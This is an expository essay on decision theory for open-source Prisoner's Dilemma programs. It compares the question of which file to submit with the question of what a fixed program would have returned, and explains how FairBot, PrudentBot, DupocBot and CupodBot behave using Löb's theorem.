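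The addition comes from a thought experiment in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009). Two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are each about to multiply 123 by 456. You inspected both completely before they left Earth, but you haven't done the sum yourself. Under the usual rules for causal diagrams, once you know everything about the calculators' shared origins, you should learn nothing more about one from what the other displays. Yet if you hear that the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you will immediately expect the same on Venus. Yudkowsky concludes that the diagram needs a node for the result of 123 × 456 itself, with an arrow to each display.

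He treats an agent's decision in the same way, as the output of an abstract computation that may be running in several places. To consider a different decision, the agent changes the output of that computation and recalculates everything that depends on it. For two identical FairBots, one node stands for what FairBot returns when it reads FairBot, and arrows run from it to both Ana's action and Ben's. If we set the node to D, both programs defect and Ana earns 1.

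Yudkowsky admits that this agent imagines impossible worlds too, because its computation has only one output. He cares about whether the agent can tell that they are impossible. Someone who imagines Ana's FairBot defecting while Ben's identical copy cooperates can see the inconsistency immediately, but if they imagine both defecting, they can't see it without first finding out what FairBot returns. This argument works for an agent that is still deciding, but it is weaker for Ana after the game, when she already knows that both programs cooperated.

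He also argues that agents who use his approach do better in problems like Newcomb's, and that they can test their predictions, because if they try the other option once, out of curiosity, they get the result they expected. With programs, it's hard to say what trying the other option would mean. Ana could send a file that defects against FairBot, and Ben's program would then defect and she would earn 1. But that is a different file, so this would test the answer to the program-choice question. (Taylor's proposal to let the code vary builds on this kind of substitution.) Or she could keep her file and tamper with her computer so that it outputs D. Ben's program would not detect the tampering, so it would still cooperate and she would earn 5. Yudkowsky gives causal decision theorists a similar reply, in which an outside force presses the button for them. Neither test makes FairBot itself return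 D, which is impossible.

#### What the supposition must not imply

Any program that picks the best option faces a further difficulty. In Drescher's version, options are numbered from 1 upwards, and each is worth its own number. An agent works out that option 7 is worth 7 and then considers option 6. It reasons, "Suppose I choose 6. I always choose the best option, and I know of one worth 7, so 6 must be worth at least 7." This conclusion is false, because option 6 is worth only 6.

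The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A program calculates that cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1, then supposes that it defects. Because it returns only the better option, it concludes that defecting earns at least 3, which contradicts its calculation.

Yudkowsky avoids this by cutting the arrows that lead into the output. When the program supposes that it returns D, it can recalculate what its copies do and what it earns, but it can't infer anything about the reasoning that would have led to D. Supposing an output has to work differently from observing one, because a program that saw a copy of itself defect could reasonably infer that defecting had come out best.

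Supposing a different output requires a way to tell which logical facts are upstream of the output and which are downstream. Yudkowsky later called this a much less solved problem and suggested two approaches. The program could let its supposition change what other machines do but forbid any new conclusions about its own reasoning. Or logical facts could have something like a causal order, with "defecting is worth more" coming before "the output is D". The arrows in an ordinary causal diagram represent physical influences that one can check by experiment, but it's not clear what would play that role for facts of arithmetic.

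*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists other gaps, including one that affects FairBot. Yudkowsky had no complete method for drawing the diagram when computations reason about each other abstractly instead of simulating each other. Two identical FairBots can share a node. But if Ben's FairBot is written in a different programming language, the obvious diagram has two nodes with an arrow in each direction, since each program's action depends on a proof about the other's. These arrows form a loop, which causal diagrams of this kind don't allow.

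### Which computation is it?

In October 2009 the economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic objection. Under Yudkowsky's theory, an agent should choose as if it controlled the output of the computation it is running, but no physical object runs just one computation, because we can divide any object into a program and its data in many ways. At one extreme, the laws of physics are the program and the arrangement of particles is the data. Everything in the universe then runs the same program, and an agent would choose as if it controlled every object. At the other extreme, each distinct physical state is a program of its own with no data, and an agent would choose as if it controlled only itself at that moment. The theory therefore seems to give a different recommendation for each way of dividing objects into program and data.

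Yudkowsky answered that it shouldn't matter where you draw the line around "the same computation". If you type 3 + 3 into a calculator and see 6, you can take this as a fact about addition or about that arrangement of transistors. Either way, you should reach compatible conclusions about the next calculator if you reason soundly. The theory therefore doesn't need a list of objects that count as the same computation. The agent starts from one mathematical fact, the output of the formula it uses to choose, and works out what else follows.

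Dai agreed that a general theory of reasoning about unknown logical facts would make Hanson's question unnecessary, but nobody had one. He gave the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between players whose programs are similar but not identical, and asked whether one of them should consider itself in control of both moves or only its own. Yudkowsky replied that an onlooker who learned one player's move and had to infer the other's would face the same puzzle, so it belongs to logical reasoning in general and not to his theory. He seems right about where the problem lies, but his reply doesn't solve it.

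Dai suggested that decision theories could take the division into program and data as given until someone finds a better answer, just as they already take as given things like the agent's preferences and initial probabilities. He thought the right division was obvious in most problems.

An open-source game supplies much of this input. Ana's program is the file she sent, and its data is the file Ben sent. But one could draw the line between program and data elsewhere. The tournament's computer might run both files through a single interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions. If the interpreter is "the program", then both files are its data and its output is a pair of actions. In a similar case in the 2012 post, even the causal agent cooperates if the game gets both players' moves by calling the same function, because the agent regards itself as controlling both. It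 defects if the second player is an identical function under another name.

### Impossible suppositions in philosophy

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. Their standard example involves Thomas Hobbes, who believed he had squared the circle, which is impossible. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, compare two sentences about him. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, sick children in Afghanistan would have been cured" seems false, while "If Hobbes had squared the circle, we would have been surprised" seems true.

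The usual theory of counterfactuals makes both true. On this theory, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in all the closest possible worlds where its "if" part holds, so it is automatically true when there are no such worlds. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles* surveys the debate over this result. Philosophers who accept it are called vacuists. Timothy Williamson, a vacuist, attributes the contrary intuition to a misapplied rule of thumb. We normally treat "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B" as incompatible, which works well as long as A is possible. Nonvacuists think that some counterpossibles are false, and *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) defends that view as common sense.

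For Ana, vacuism has the same effect as the material conditional. It makes it true that if her FairBot had defected, she would have earned 5, and also true that she would have earned 1. Anyone who wants guidance from the fixed-output question must either reject vacuism or replace the counterfactual with something like Slepnev's search for proofs.

Some counterpossibles about computation are definitely true or false. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny, 2018) discusses the validity problem, which is to determine whether any given formula is a truth of logic. No algorithm can solve this problem or the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually stops. Still, if the validity problem were solvable, the halting problem would be too, because any question about halting can be turned into a question about validity. But it would not follow from a solution to the validity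 problem that an algorithm could identify all the truths of arithmetic. This gives some support to letting Ben's action follow from Ana's, since FairBot's rule also links one computational fact to another.

Nonvacuists usually add impossible worlds to the standard theory and look for the closest ones. Kocurek notes that it is hard to say what makes one impossible world closer than another. In Ana's case, the closest world where her FairBot defects could be one where Ben's defects too or one where his keeps cooperating, which is the disagreement between 1 and 5 again. Huang and Wen's logic doesn't settle this either. They keep ordinary logic for suppositions such as gold having atomic number 50, where gold would presumably still be a metal. For outright contradictions, they allow worlds where any combination of statements can be true.

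Kocurek repeats an example by the philosopher David Vander Laan that resembles FairBot's situation. A student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The claim that arithmetic would be consistent if this program were to print "Contradiction!" sounds false, even though arithmetic is consistent and a faulty computer could print anything. We seem to assume that the computer is working properly and imagine that the mathematics is different. If we treat FairBot the same way, we suppose that it returned D because it found no proof that Ben's program cooperates. Ben's identical program would then have found no proof that Ana's cooperates, and she would earn 1.

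This is an intuition about one example, not a general rule. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, needs a theory of counterpossibles, and that its proponents admit they don't have a satisfactory one.

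## Cases where the two questions give different advice

Whether the two questions lead to the same advice depends largely on whether Ben's program responds to the text of Ana's file, to the action her program returns, or to neither. In each case below, Ana compares cooperating with defecting, first by changing her file and then by supposing that the file she sent returned a different action.

### Programs that match a stored text

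Suppose Ana and Ben agree on two files in advance, hers in Python and his in BASIC. Each program cooperates only if the other's text matches the agreed one. The files can't contain each other word for word, because each would have to be longer than the other. But each can contain instructions for rebuilding the other's text, much as Howard's MIRROR contains what it needs to recognise its own. Both texts match, so both programs cooperate and Ana earns 3.

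If Ana had submitted any other file, Ben's program would have found a mismatch and defected. She would have earned at most 1, just as she would against CliqueBot, so she should keep the file she has.

Now suppose the same file had returned D. Its text is unchanged, and Ben's program never computes what Ana's returns, so it still finds a match and cooperates, and Ana earns 5. On this reasoning, her program should have defected.

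The example uses two different programs because two CliqueBots would run the same code on the same text, and one could argue that supposing D for one means supposing D for both. That argument is much weaker when the programs differ. Someone could prove that Ana's and Ben's programs return the same action by running both. But if that were enough, supposing D for Ana's program would also mean supposing D for CooperateBot whenever the two cooperated, even though CooperateBot ignores her program.

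The supposed output works like an undetectable deviation, because it changes Ana's action without changing what Ben's program reads. Duclaux and colleagues show by counting that no real file can do this in a fully transparent game. If a player has undetectable deviations, every group of programs that the opponent can't tell apart must contain at least one program for each action. The Prisoner's Dilemma has two actions, so each group needs at least two programs. When Ben's program reads the full text, each group contains only one program. Ana therefore can't get the 5 by choosing a file.

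### The same function, unseen

In the second case Ana and Ben submit identical files, but neither program can read the other player's file. Changing Ana's file therefore can't affect Ben's action, and she earns more by defecting whatever he does. If the shared function returns C, Ana earns 3, and she would have earned 5 by submitting a file that defects. If it returns D, she earns 1, and she would have earned 0 by submitting a file that cooperates.

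The fixed-output question points the other way if we suppose a different output for the function itself. The game calls one function twice. If that function returns C, both programs cooperate and Ana earns 3. If it returns D, both defect and she earns 1. (Holding Ben's action fixed instead would give the same payoffs as changing her file.)

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) credits the political scientist Steven Brams and the philosopher David Lewis with pointing out in the 1970s that a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles Newcomb's problem. Philosophers still disagree about whether to cooperate with an exact copy. The paper avoids this dispute by taking the point of view of the people who submit the programs, because they are in an ordinary strategic situation. That is a good reason to ask which program to choose, but it doesn't tell us what the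 copies should do if they are the ones deciding.

Neither question always favours cooperation. Asking about a different file favours it when Ben's program checks Ana's text, and asking about a different output favours it when both programs are the same function.

### A FairBot opponent

Suppose Ben submits FairBot and Ana submits a program that FairBot cooperates with, such as a FairBot written in another language. If she had submitted a program that defects, FairBot would have found no proof of cooperation, and she would have earned 1. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) relies on a more general version of this fact, which is that the best reply to FairBot, or to any of several related programs, earns the payoff for mutual cooperation.

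If Ana's actual file had returned D, and we let Ben's action depend on hers, she would also have earned 1, so the two questions give the same advice. If we instead hold Ben's action fixed, she would have earned 5, so they give different advice.

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes two FairBots as forming a loop, in which each program bases its output on the other's. The essay contrasts this with a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary simultaneous game, where players who learned each other's actions would not want to change their own, but no player's action depends on another's. Holding Ben's action fixed treats the FairBots like those ordinary players, for whom mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

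Both questions can also lead to defection when Ben's program responds to Ana's output. The same essay describes ContrarianBot, which defects if it can prove that the other program cooperates, and cooperates if it can't. Against ContrarianBot, CooperateBot earns 0 and DefectBot earns 5. If CooperateBot itself had returned D, and proofs remained reliable, ContrarianBot could not have proved that it cooperates. ContrarianBot would then have cooperated, and Ana would again have earned 5.

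### Opponents that ignore what they read

Both questions advise Ana to defect when Ben submits CooperateBot or DefectBot, because his action then depends on neither her program's text nor its output. Suppose she has submitted FairBot. Against CooperateBot, it cooperates and earns 3, but she would have earned 5 if she had submitted a program that defects or if FairBot had returned D. Against DefectBot, it defects and earns 1, and she would have earned 0 if she had submitted a program that cooperates or if FairBot had returned C.

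This agreement depends partly on which program Ana submits. If she and her opponent had both submitted CooperateBot, they would be running the same function. If that function returned D, both programs would defect and she would get 1, whereas she would get 5 by submitting DefectBot instead.

It also depends on her knowing what Ben has submitted. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld gave a reason to be wary of exploiting CooperateBot. Ben might choose at random between CooperateBot and a second program, which cooperates only if Ana's program would cooperate with CooperateBot. Let r be the probability of the second program. If Ana's program defects against both, she averages

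5(1 − r) + r = 5 − 4r.

If it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against the second program, she averages

3(1 − r) + 5r = 3 + 2r.

When r is above 1/3, the second plan is better, so Ana should submit a program that cooperates with CooperateBot. But if that program reads CooperateBot's text, supposing that it returns D still gives 5 instead of 3, so the two questions give different advice. Oesterheld's version has a longer list of programs, each of which checks how Ana's program treats the one below it on the list.

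The table leaves out that uncertainty and shows the most Ana can earn with each action, with the better option in bold. In the two right-hand columns, Ben's action changes with Ana's output if his program is the same function as hers or bases its action on hers. In the last two rows, her own file is FairBot.

| Ben's program | A file that cooperates | A file that defects | Her own file returns C | Her own file returns D |
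|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a stored text | **3** | 1 | 3 | **5** |
| Same function as Ana's, unseen, returning C | 3 | **5** | **3** | 1 |
| FairBot | **3** | 1 | **3** | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 3 | **5** | 3 | **5** |
| DefectBot | 0 | **1** | 0 | **1** |

### Which program would have defected?

The program-choice question has an exact answer once Ana names a file. The question "What if I had submitted a program that defects here?" leaves the file unspecified. That makes no difference in the table, because each of Ben's programs responds in the same way to every file that defects against it. Other programs can respond differently to two files that both defect against them.

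Suppose Ana's FairBot faces TitForTatBot, which does to her program whatever her program would do to CooperateBot. Both cooperate. Ana could have submitted a program that defects against TitForTatBot in several ways:

- She could add a special case to FairBot: "if the other program is TitForTatBot, return D."
- She could rewrite the whole program in another language, while giving it the same policy as FairBot with the special case.
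- She could submit DefectBot.

The patched FairBot and the rewritten program both still cooperate with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with them and Ana earns 5 with either. She earns 1 if she submits DefectBot.

The results change if Ben's program compares texts. Suppose it cooperates with any file that is at least 95% identical to FairBot, and Ana's special case names this program instead of TitForTatBot. If the patch is short enough, the patched FairBot earns 5, while the rewritten program and DefectBot each earn 1. If Ben's program cooperates only with FairBot's exact text, all three earn 1.

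*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* has an example in which the response varies gradually. Each player submits a numerical threshold, and each player's program sees only a score, which is the distance between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. A program cooperates if its score is no higher than its own threshold. The payoffs are the usual ones, except that defecting against a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5.

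If both players submit a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate and each player earns 3. If Ana submits 1/2 instead, her program receives a score of 1/2 plus the random amount, so it almost always defects. Ben's program still cooperates half the time, so she averages 2.5. If she submits 0, both programs defect and she earns 1. Both alternatives make her program defect and earn her less than cooperating, but submitting 1/2 earns her much more than submitting 0.

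The description "a program that cooperates here" can be just as vague. CooperateBot and FairBot both cooperate with PrudentBot, but PrudentBot also checks whether its opponent would defect against DefectBot. FairBot passes that test and earns 3, while CooperateBot fails it and earns 0.

### The smallest edit

Jessica Taylor's essay *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* proposes replacing the impossible supposition with a possible one, that if a program had acted differently, its code would have been different. A reader objected that this doesn't tell us which code it would have had. Taylor agreed, and said that the choice of code makes no difference in most decision problems but that leaving it unspecified still presents theoretical problems.

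Another reader suggested a way to choose the alternative code. If the actual code is A, the alternative is A′, which is identical to A except that it returns the other action in this situation. The idea comes from Pearl's twin networks, which place a second copy of a causal model beside the first and change only what the supposition requires. Taylor accepted this as one version of the proposal, in which the code changes as little as possible.

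However, a small change in what a program does can require a large change in its text. To change FairBot's output on one input, Ana has to add a special case that identifies Ben's program, which could take many lines. FairBot returns C if it finds a proof and D otherwise, so she could also make it defect by changing that C to a D, but it would then defect against everyone. Against TitForTatBot, she earns 5 with the long edit and 1 with the one-letter edit. Anyone who wants the smallest edit therefore has to say whether they mean the smallest change in text or in policy.

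The reader's definition of A′ suggests measuring policy, which leads to the special case. Taylor called inserting special cases a "stupid" way to work out what would have happened, because a problem like Troll Bridge could punish it. (In that thought experiment, a troll destroys a bridge if an agent crosses it for a bad reason.)

An opponent in a program game can do the same. Suppose Ana has submitted DefectBot, and Ben's program first searches her file for any clause that singles out a particular opponent. If it finds one, it defects. Otherwise, it cooperates if it can prove that her program cooperates with it. DefectBot contains no such clause, but it always defects, so Ben's program defects too and Ana earns 1.

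Ana would have earned 3 by submitting CooperateBot, but supposing that her own program had cooperated gives her 0, which suggests that defecting was the better choice. The smallest change to her program's policy that would make it cooperate is a new clause, "if the other program is Ben's, return C". Ben's program would find this clause and defect. Because it defects in response to the clause, which CooperateBot doesn't contain, the 0 doesn't show how it treats ordinary cooperators.

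Ben could have practical reasons to look for special cases. The "troll" programs that made full cooperation less certain in Duclaux and colleagues' simulations are CooperateBots with a single exception. Filan also described a tournament on the prediction-market site Manifold, where entrants could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. He realised afterwards that entrants should have bet on one program and submitted others that cooperated with it and defected against everyone else.

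### Text and behaviour

One response to these difficulties is to rule out opponents that react to how a program is written. Decision theorists have a similar concern about fairness. In the 2026 interview, Filan imagined someone who works out which decision theory you use, punches you if it is a particular one, and otherwise gives you $1 million. A problem like this can make any theory look bad. Oesterheld replied that most people would probably want the outcome to depend on your behaviour, but he thought this condition wasn't enough.

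For program games, the condition is that Ben's program should treat any two programs with the same policy alike. If

run(p ‖ r) = run(p′ ‖ r) for every program r,

then a program q that depends only on behaviour satisfies

run(q ‖ p) = run(q ‖ p′).

CliqueBot violates this condition. Another file can store the original CliqueBot's text and cooperate only with programs that match it. This file cooperates with CliqueBot and nothing else, so it has the same policy as CliqueBot. But its text is different, so CliqueBot defects against it. If Ben has submitted CliqueBot, Ana earns 3 by submitting CliqueBot and 0 by submitting this file. Adding a space to CliqueBot wouldn't show the violation, because that changes its policy too.

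Many entrants in the Manifold tournament wrote programs that searched the opponent's code for a string indicating cooperation. Filan thought this strategy didn't quite make sense on reflection, but that simple checks were better than nothing for programs that had to be short and fast.

Programs that respond to behaviour can cooperate with a wider range of opponents. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot, a modified PrudentBot and a program that usually simulates its opponent and copies the result all cooperate with one another, although they work quite differently. CliqueBot defects against all three, and they defect against it. In the interview, Oesterheld said that researchers usually treat this kind of robustness as an intuitive idea and don't define it formally.

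*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) defines one class of such programs. A program in this class can use the other programs only by running them, and it can run them only against each other or against programs in the class. The restriction on opponents stops a program from getting information about another program's text indirectly. Without it, Ben's program could run Ana's against a third program that inspects the text of Ana's program. If Ana's program copies its opponent's action, its output would then reveal what the third program found. In a three-player game, two programs could use this kind of indirect information to treat a third differently because of its wording alone, even though each of them only runs other programs.

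A program's text can also matter when its opponent bases its choice on proofs. Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program such as a large neural network. If such a network had the same policy as CooperateBot, DupocBot might reach its limit on proof length before finding a proof that the network cooperates. DupocBot would then cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against the network.

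"A program that defects here" is not specific enough to determine Ana's payoff, even if Ben's program ignores the text of hers. TitForTatBot only runs Ana's program and never inspects its wording, yet it cooperates with the patched FairBot and defects against DefectBot, because those two programs treat CooperateBot differently. All defecting files earn the same payoff only if Ben's program responds to them all in the same way, regardless of what they would do in other games.

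FairBot does this for defection but not for cooperation. Suppose Ana submits ContrarianBot against Ben's FairBot. If FairBot could prove that ContrarianBot cooperates, it would cooperate too. ContrarianBot could then prove that FairBot cooperates and would defect, so FairBot would have proved a false statement. A sound proof system doesn't allow this, so FairBot defects. ContrarianBot finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, so it cooperates, and Ana earns 0. If she had submitted CooperateBot, it would also have cooperated, but she would have earned 3.

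## Programs that cooperate without comparing their own options

The best-known cooperating programs never work out what would happen if they defected. CliqueBot checks whether the other program's source code matches its own, and FairBot searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues note that programs of this kind make no reference to payoffs, so they have no basis for ranking their options. Both programs still cooperate with copies of themselves. CliqueBot does so because the source code matches, while proving that FairBot does so requires Löb's theorem.

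### FairBot against FairBot

Suppose Ana and Ben both submit FairBot. Ana's program cooperates only if it can prove that Ben's does, and Ben's cooperates only if it can prove that Ana's does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the code. Critch and colleagues posed this puzzle, with DupocBot as the program, to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and about 95% guessed that the programs would defect. They usually reasoned that Ana's program would have to prove that Ben's proves that Ana's proves, and so on without end, which no finite proof could contain.

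In fact both programs cooperate, as Slepnev first proved. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □P be the statement "there is a proof of P". FairBot looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. Barasz and colleagues give the argument in three steps:

1. If FairBot finds a proof of P, its code makes it return C, and P is then true. Peano arithmetic can prove this by examining the code, so it proves □P → P.
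2. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, it also proves P.
3. So a proof of P exists. Ana's program finds it, Ben's program finds it, and both return C.

Peano arithmetic can't prove □P → P for every statement P, even though its proofs are reliable. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that all its proofs are reliable. If Peano arithmetic could prove "if there is a proof that DefectBot cooperates, then DefectBot cooperates", Löb's theorem would give a proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. FairBot is different because it acts on the proof, and its action makes the proved statement true.

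Löb's theorem itself relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Logicians have a general method for constructing a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ is provable, then P". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. Peano arithmetic can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Putting this together with Ψ, it can prove P. Therefore □Ψ → □P.
2. FairBot's code gives □P → P, so □Ψ → P.
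3. But "□Ψ → P" is what Ψ amounts to, so we have just proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ is provable, P follows from step 2.

The argument uses only one fact about the code, which is what FairBot does when it finds a proof. It never follows Ana's search into Ben's and back again, so there is no regress.

The two programs don't need to be identical. Suppose Ana and Ben wrote their FairBots in different languages. Let A be "Ana's program cooperates with Ben's" and B be "Ben's program cooperates with Ana's". Their code gives □B → A and □A → B. A proof of "A and B" would contain a proof of each, so both programs would cooperate, which means that

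□(A and B) → (A and B).

By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. The two programs can use different axioms, as long as both sets are strong enough for this derivation. Barasz and colleagues point out that the programs would still cooperate if one had an axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other had an axiom that it is inconsistent.

Nobody supposes at any point that FairBot defects. Barasz and colleagues nevertheless describe the problem as one about counterfactuals, such as "what would they do if I did this", and call provability "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". That description seems too strong for FairBot, which searches for a proof of a plain statement about what the other program does on its actual input. It better fits programs that search for proofs about other inputs, or for proofs of conditionals.

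### Proofs of limited length

DupocBot stops searching at a fixed length k, so it needs a proof that fits within that limit. In 2019 Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case. Let P(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system can show, for every k above some threshold, that if P(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then P(k) is true. Then for every k above some possibly higher threshold, P(k) has a proof of at most k characters. If P(k) is "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with itself", the condition follows directly from DupocBot's code, so two DupocBots with a large enough limit cooperate. Their limits don't have to be equal, as Oesterheld mentioned in his interview with Filan.

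The proof fits because its length depends on the number of digits in k, not on k itself. It never lists the k-character strings that DupocBot might try. Critch and colleagues assumed that a proof system can verify its own proofs with an amount of work proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues replaced this assumption with a weaker bound that they proved for a specific system. Proving the bound took up 96,000 of their 159,000 lines of Lean.

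Finding the proof by trying every string is impractical. In a discussion of *AI cooperation in practice* (2010), Slepnev guessed that a similar proof would be about 10,000 bits long. A commenter estimated that a computer the size of the universe could check every proof only up to a length of about 500. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues note that if both programs try the right proof first, they cooperate within a fraction of a second.

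### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as its proof system is sound. Its weakness is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, even though it could earn more by defecting.

PrudentBot fixes this by requiring two proofs before it returns C:

- the other program cooperates with PrudentBot, and
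- the other program defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the test about DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects and earns 5. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both tests, by the same kind of argument that shows two FairBots cooperate. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, since it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent does.

The test about DefectBot needs stronger axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so showing that no such proof exists requires knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot adds that assumption as an axiom for this test. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot would not cooperate with itself.

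Adding an axiom doesn't solve the problem when proofs have a limited length, because the program then needs a short proof that a search fails. Duclaux and colleagues show that whether two copies of a length-limited PrudentBot cooperate or defect depends on the answer to the same unsolved problem about proof lengths that affected their transparency experiments.

PrudentBot should ideally defect against any opponent that would cooperate regardless. To test for this, it checks what the opponent does against DefectBot, rather than what the opponent would do if PrudentBot itself defected, which is the fixed-output question.

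The substitute can be misleading. Suppose Ben's program cooperates with every text except DefectBot's. It passes both of PrudentBot's tests, so Ana's PrudentBot cooperates and she earns 3. She would have earned 5 by submitting DefectBot with an extra space. But programs that act only on what they can prove about their opponents' behaviour need some test of this kind. Barasz and colleagues show that if such a program considers only how its opponent treats it, it can't achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot.

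LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014) that it is right to take advantage of CooperateBot. They give the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. This has the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot, and the person could "cooperate" by going out and infecting their friends. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus in this way. The example is convincing for opponents that nobody designed, but less so when another player chose the program. That player may have had a reason for the choice, as in Oesterheld's example of a submitter who picks at random between CooperateBot and another program.

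### Looking for a proof of defection

CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") reverses DupocBot's rule. It searches for a proof that the other program will defect against it, returns D if it finds one, and otherwise returns C. This looks like the friendlier rule, since it cooperates by default. CupodBot also never exploits its opponent, because it defects only when the opponent does too.

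Yet two CupodBots with a large enough limit defect against each other. Let P be "CupodBot defects against CupodBot". If CupodBot finds a proof of P, it returns D, which makes P true. This gives □P → P, so Löb's theorem again gives a proof of P. Both programs find the proof and defect.

Löb's theorem applies equally to both actions. Oesterheld explained this by relabelling them A and B. A program that returns A if it can prove that its opponent returns A, and otherwise returns B, will return A against itself, whether A means cooperation or defection. Filan compared this to setting up a self-fulfilling prophecy, where one should take care to set up the good one. Because the programs contain no payoffs, the submitter has to make that choice by deciding what the program should try to prove.

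Institutions can also read each other's rules. Critch and colleagues argue that two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to predict a defection. If they become more transparent, the expectation of defection can become self-fulfilling. The researchers suggest that such organisations adopt rules like DupocBot's before increasing transparency.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

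Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot would defect against CupodBot and that CupodBot would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs are mirror images, which suggests that they should return opposite actions. This was hard to prove because swapping the letters C and D in the programs doesn't swap them inside the software that checks proofs, so a proof about one program might have no equally short counterpart for the other.

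Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem by designing a proof system in which the swap is harmless. Its symbols for C and D stand for the numbers 0 and 1, but the axioms don't specify which is which. For two programs with the same length limit, the argument is as follows:

1. Swapping C and D throughout a valid proof produces another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping C and D throughout DupocBot produces CupodBot, and the reverse. Each program's search succeeds exactly when the swapped search does, so swapping the letters in both programs reverses both actions.
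3. Let a be the action that DupocBot returns against CupodBot. After the swap, this becomes the action that CupodBot returns against DupocBot, so CupodBot returns the opposite of a.
4. Exactly one of the programs therefore cooperates. It can't be DupocBot, because DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. If Ana submits DupocBot and Ben submits CupodBot, she earns 5 and he earns 0. Two CupodBots are therefore not a program equilibrium, since either submitter could switch to DupocBot and earn 5 instead of 1.

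Unlike the results that use Löb's theorem, this one holds for every length limit, however small. But it covers only this proof system, and a system that treats the two symbols differently would need its own argument.

DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot looks for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither program finds a short enough proof, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates by default. The result depends on which proofs exist within the length limit, and neither program considers what would follow from acting differently.

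### "If I cooperate, the other cooperates"

Some programs look for a proof of a conditional about their own output. In his interview with Filan, Oesterheld described a program that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program cooperates", cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Slepnev's *AI cooperation in practice* describes a similar program, which cooperates if it can prove that it returns the same value as the other program.

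Oesterheld's program cooperates with an exact copy because both sides of the conditional are then the same statement, and "if P, then P" has a very short proof. Moving a few spaces in one of the programs makes the proof only slightly longer.

If the programs are very different, showing that they cooperate requires Löb's theorem again. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate. A conditional is true whenever its "then" part is true, so each program can prove its own conditional in a few more lines, and both cooperate. A proof of mutual cooperation would therefore make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

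This program is a borderline case because its conditional can have a false "if" part. Against DefectBot, the program defects, so "If I cooperate, DefectBot cooperates" is true as a material conditional. A program that acted on it would earn 0. But this program can't find a proof of it, because it would then cooperate while DefectBot defected, making the conditional false, and a sound system can't prove a false statement.

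A commenter raised a similar puzzle about Slepnev's program. If it defects against DefectBot, the two programs return the same value, so why doesn't it prove this and cooperate? Slepnev replied that we can conclude that it defects only by assuming that its proof checker is correct. The program can't prove that assumption, so it can't use the same argument.

Changing the conditional slightly can stop the program from cooperating. Critch and colleagues define a program, DIMCID, that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, the other program defects" and defects if it finds one. They thought it would cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, it defects against everything. When DIMCID defects, "I cooperate" is false, so the conditional is true. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore also proves the conditional, and finding that proof makes DIMCID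 defect. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists for any opponent.

During the interview, Filan suggested another variant, which cooperates if it can prove "if I defect, the other program defects", a condition that sounds like a sensible check for retaliation. The program cooperates with itself, but Oesterheld pointed out that it also cooperates with DefectBot. In fact, it cooperates with every program, by the same reasoning that makes DIMCID always defect.

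The table shows what each of these programs returns when its limit is large enough.

| Looks for a proof that | If found | Otherwise | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other cooperates (DupocBot) | C | D | C | D | C |
| The other defects (CupodBot) | D | C | C | D | D |
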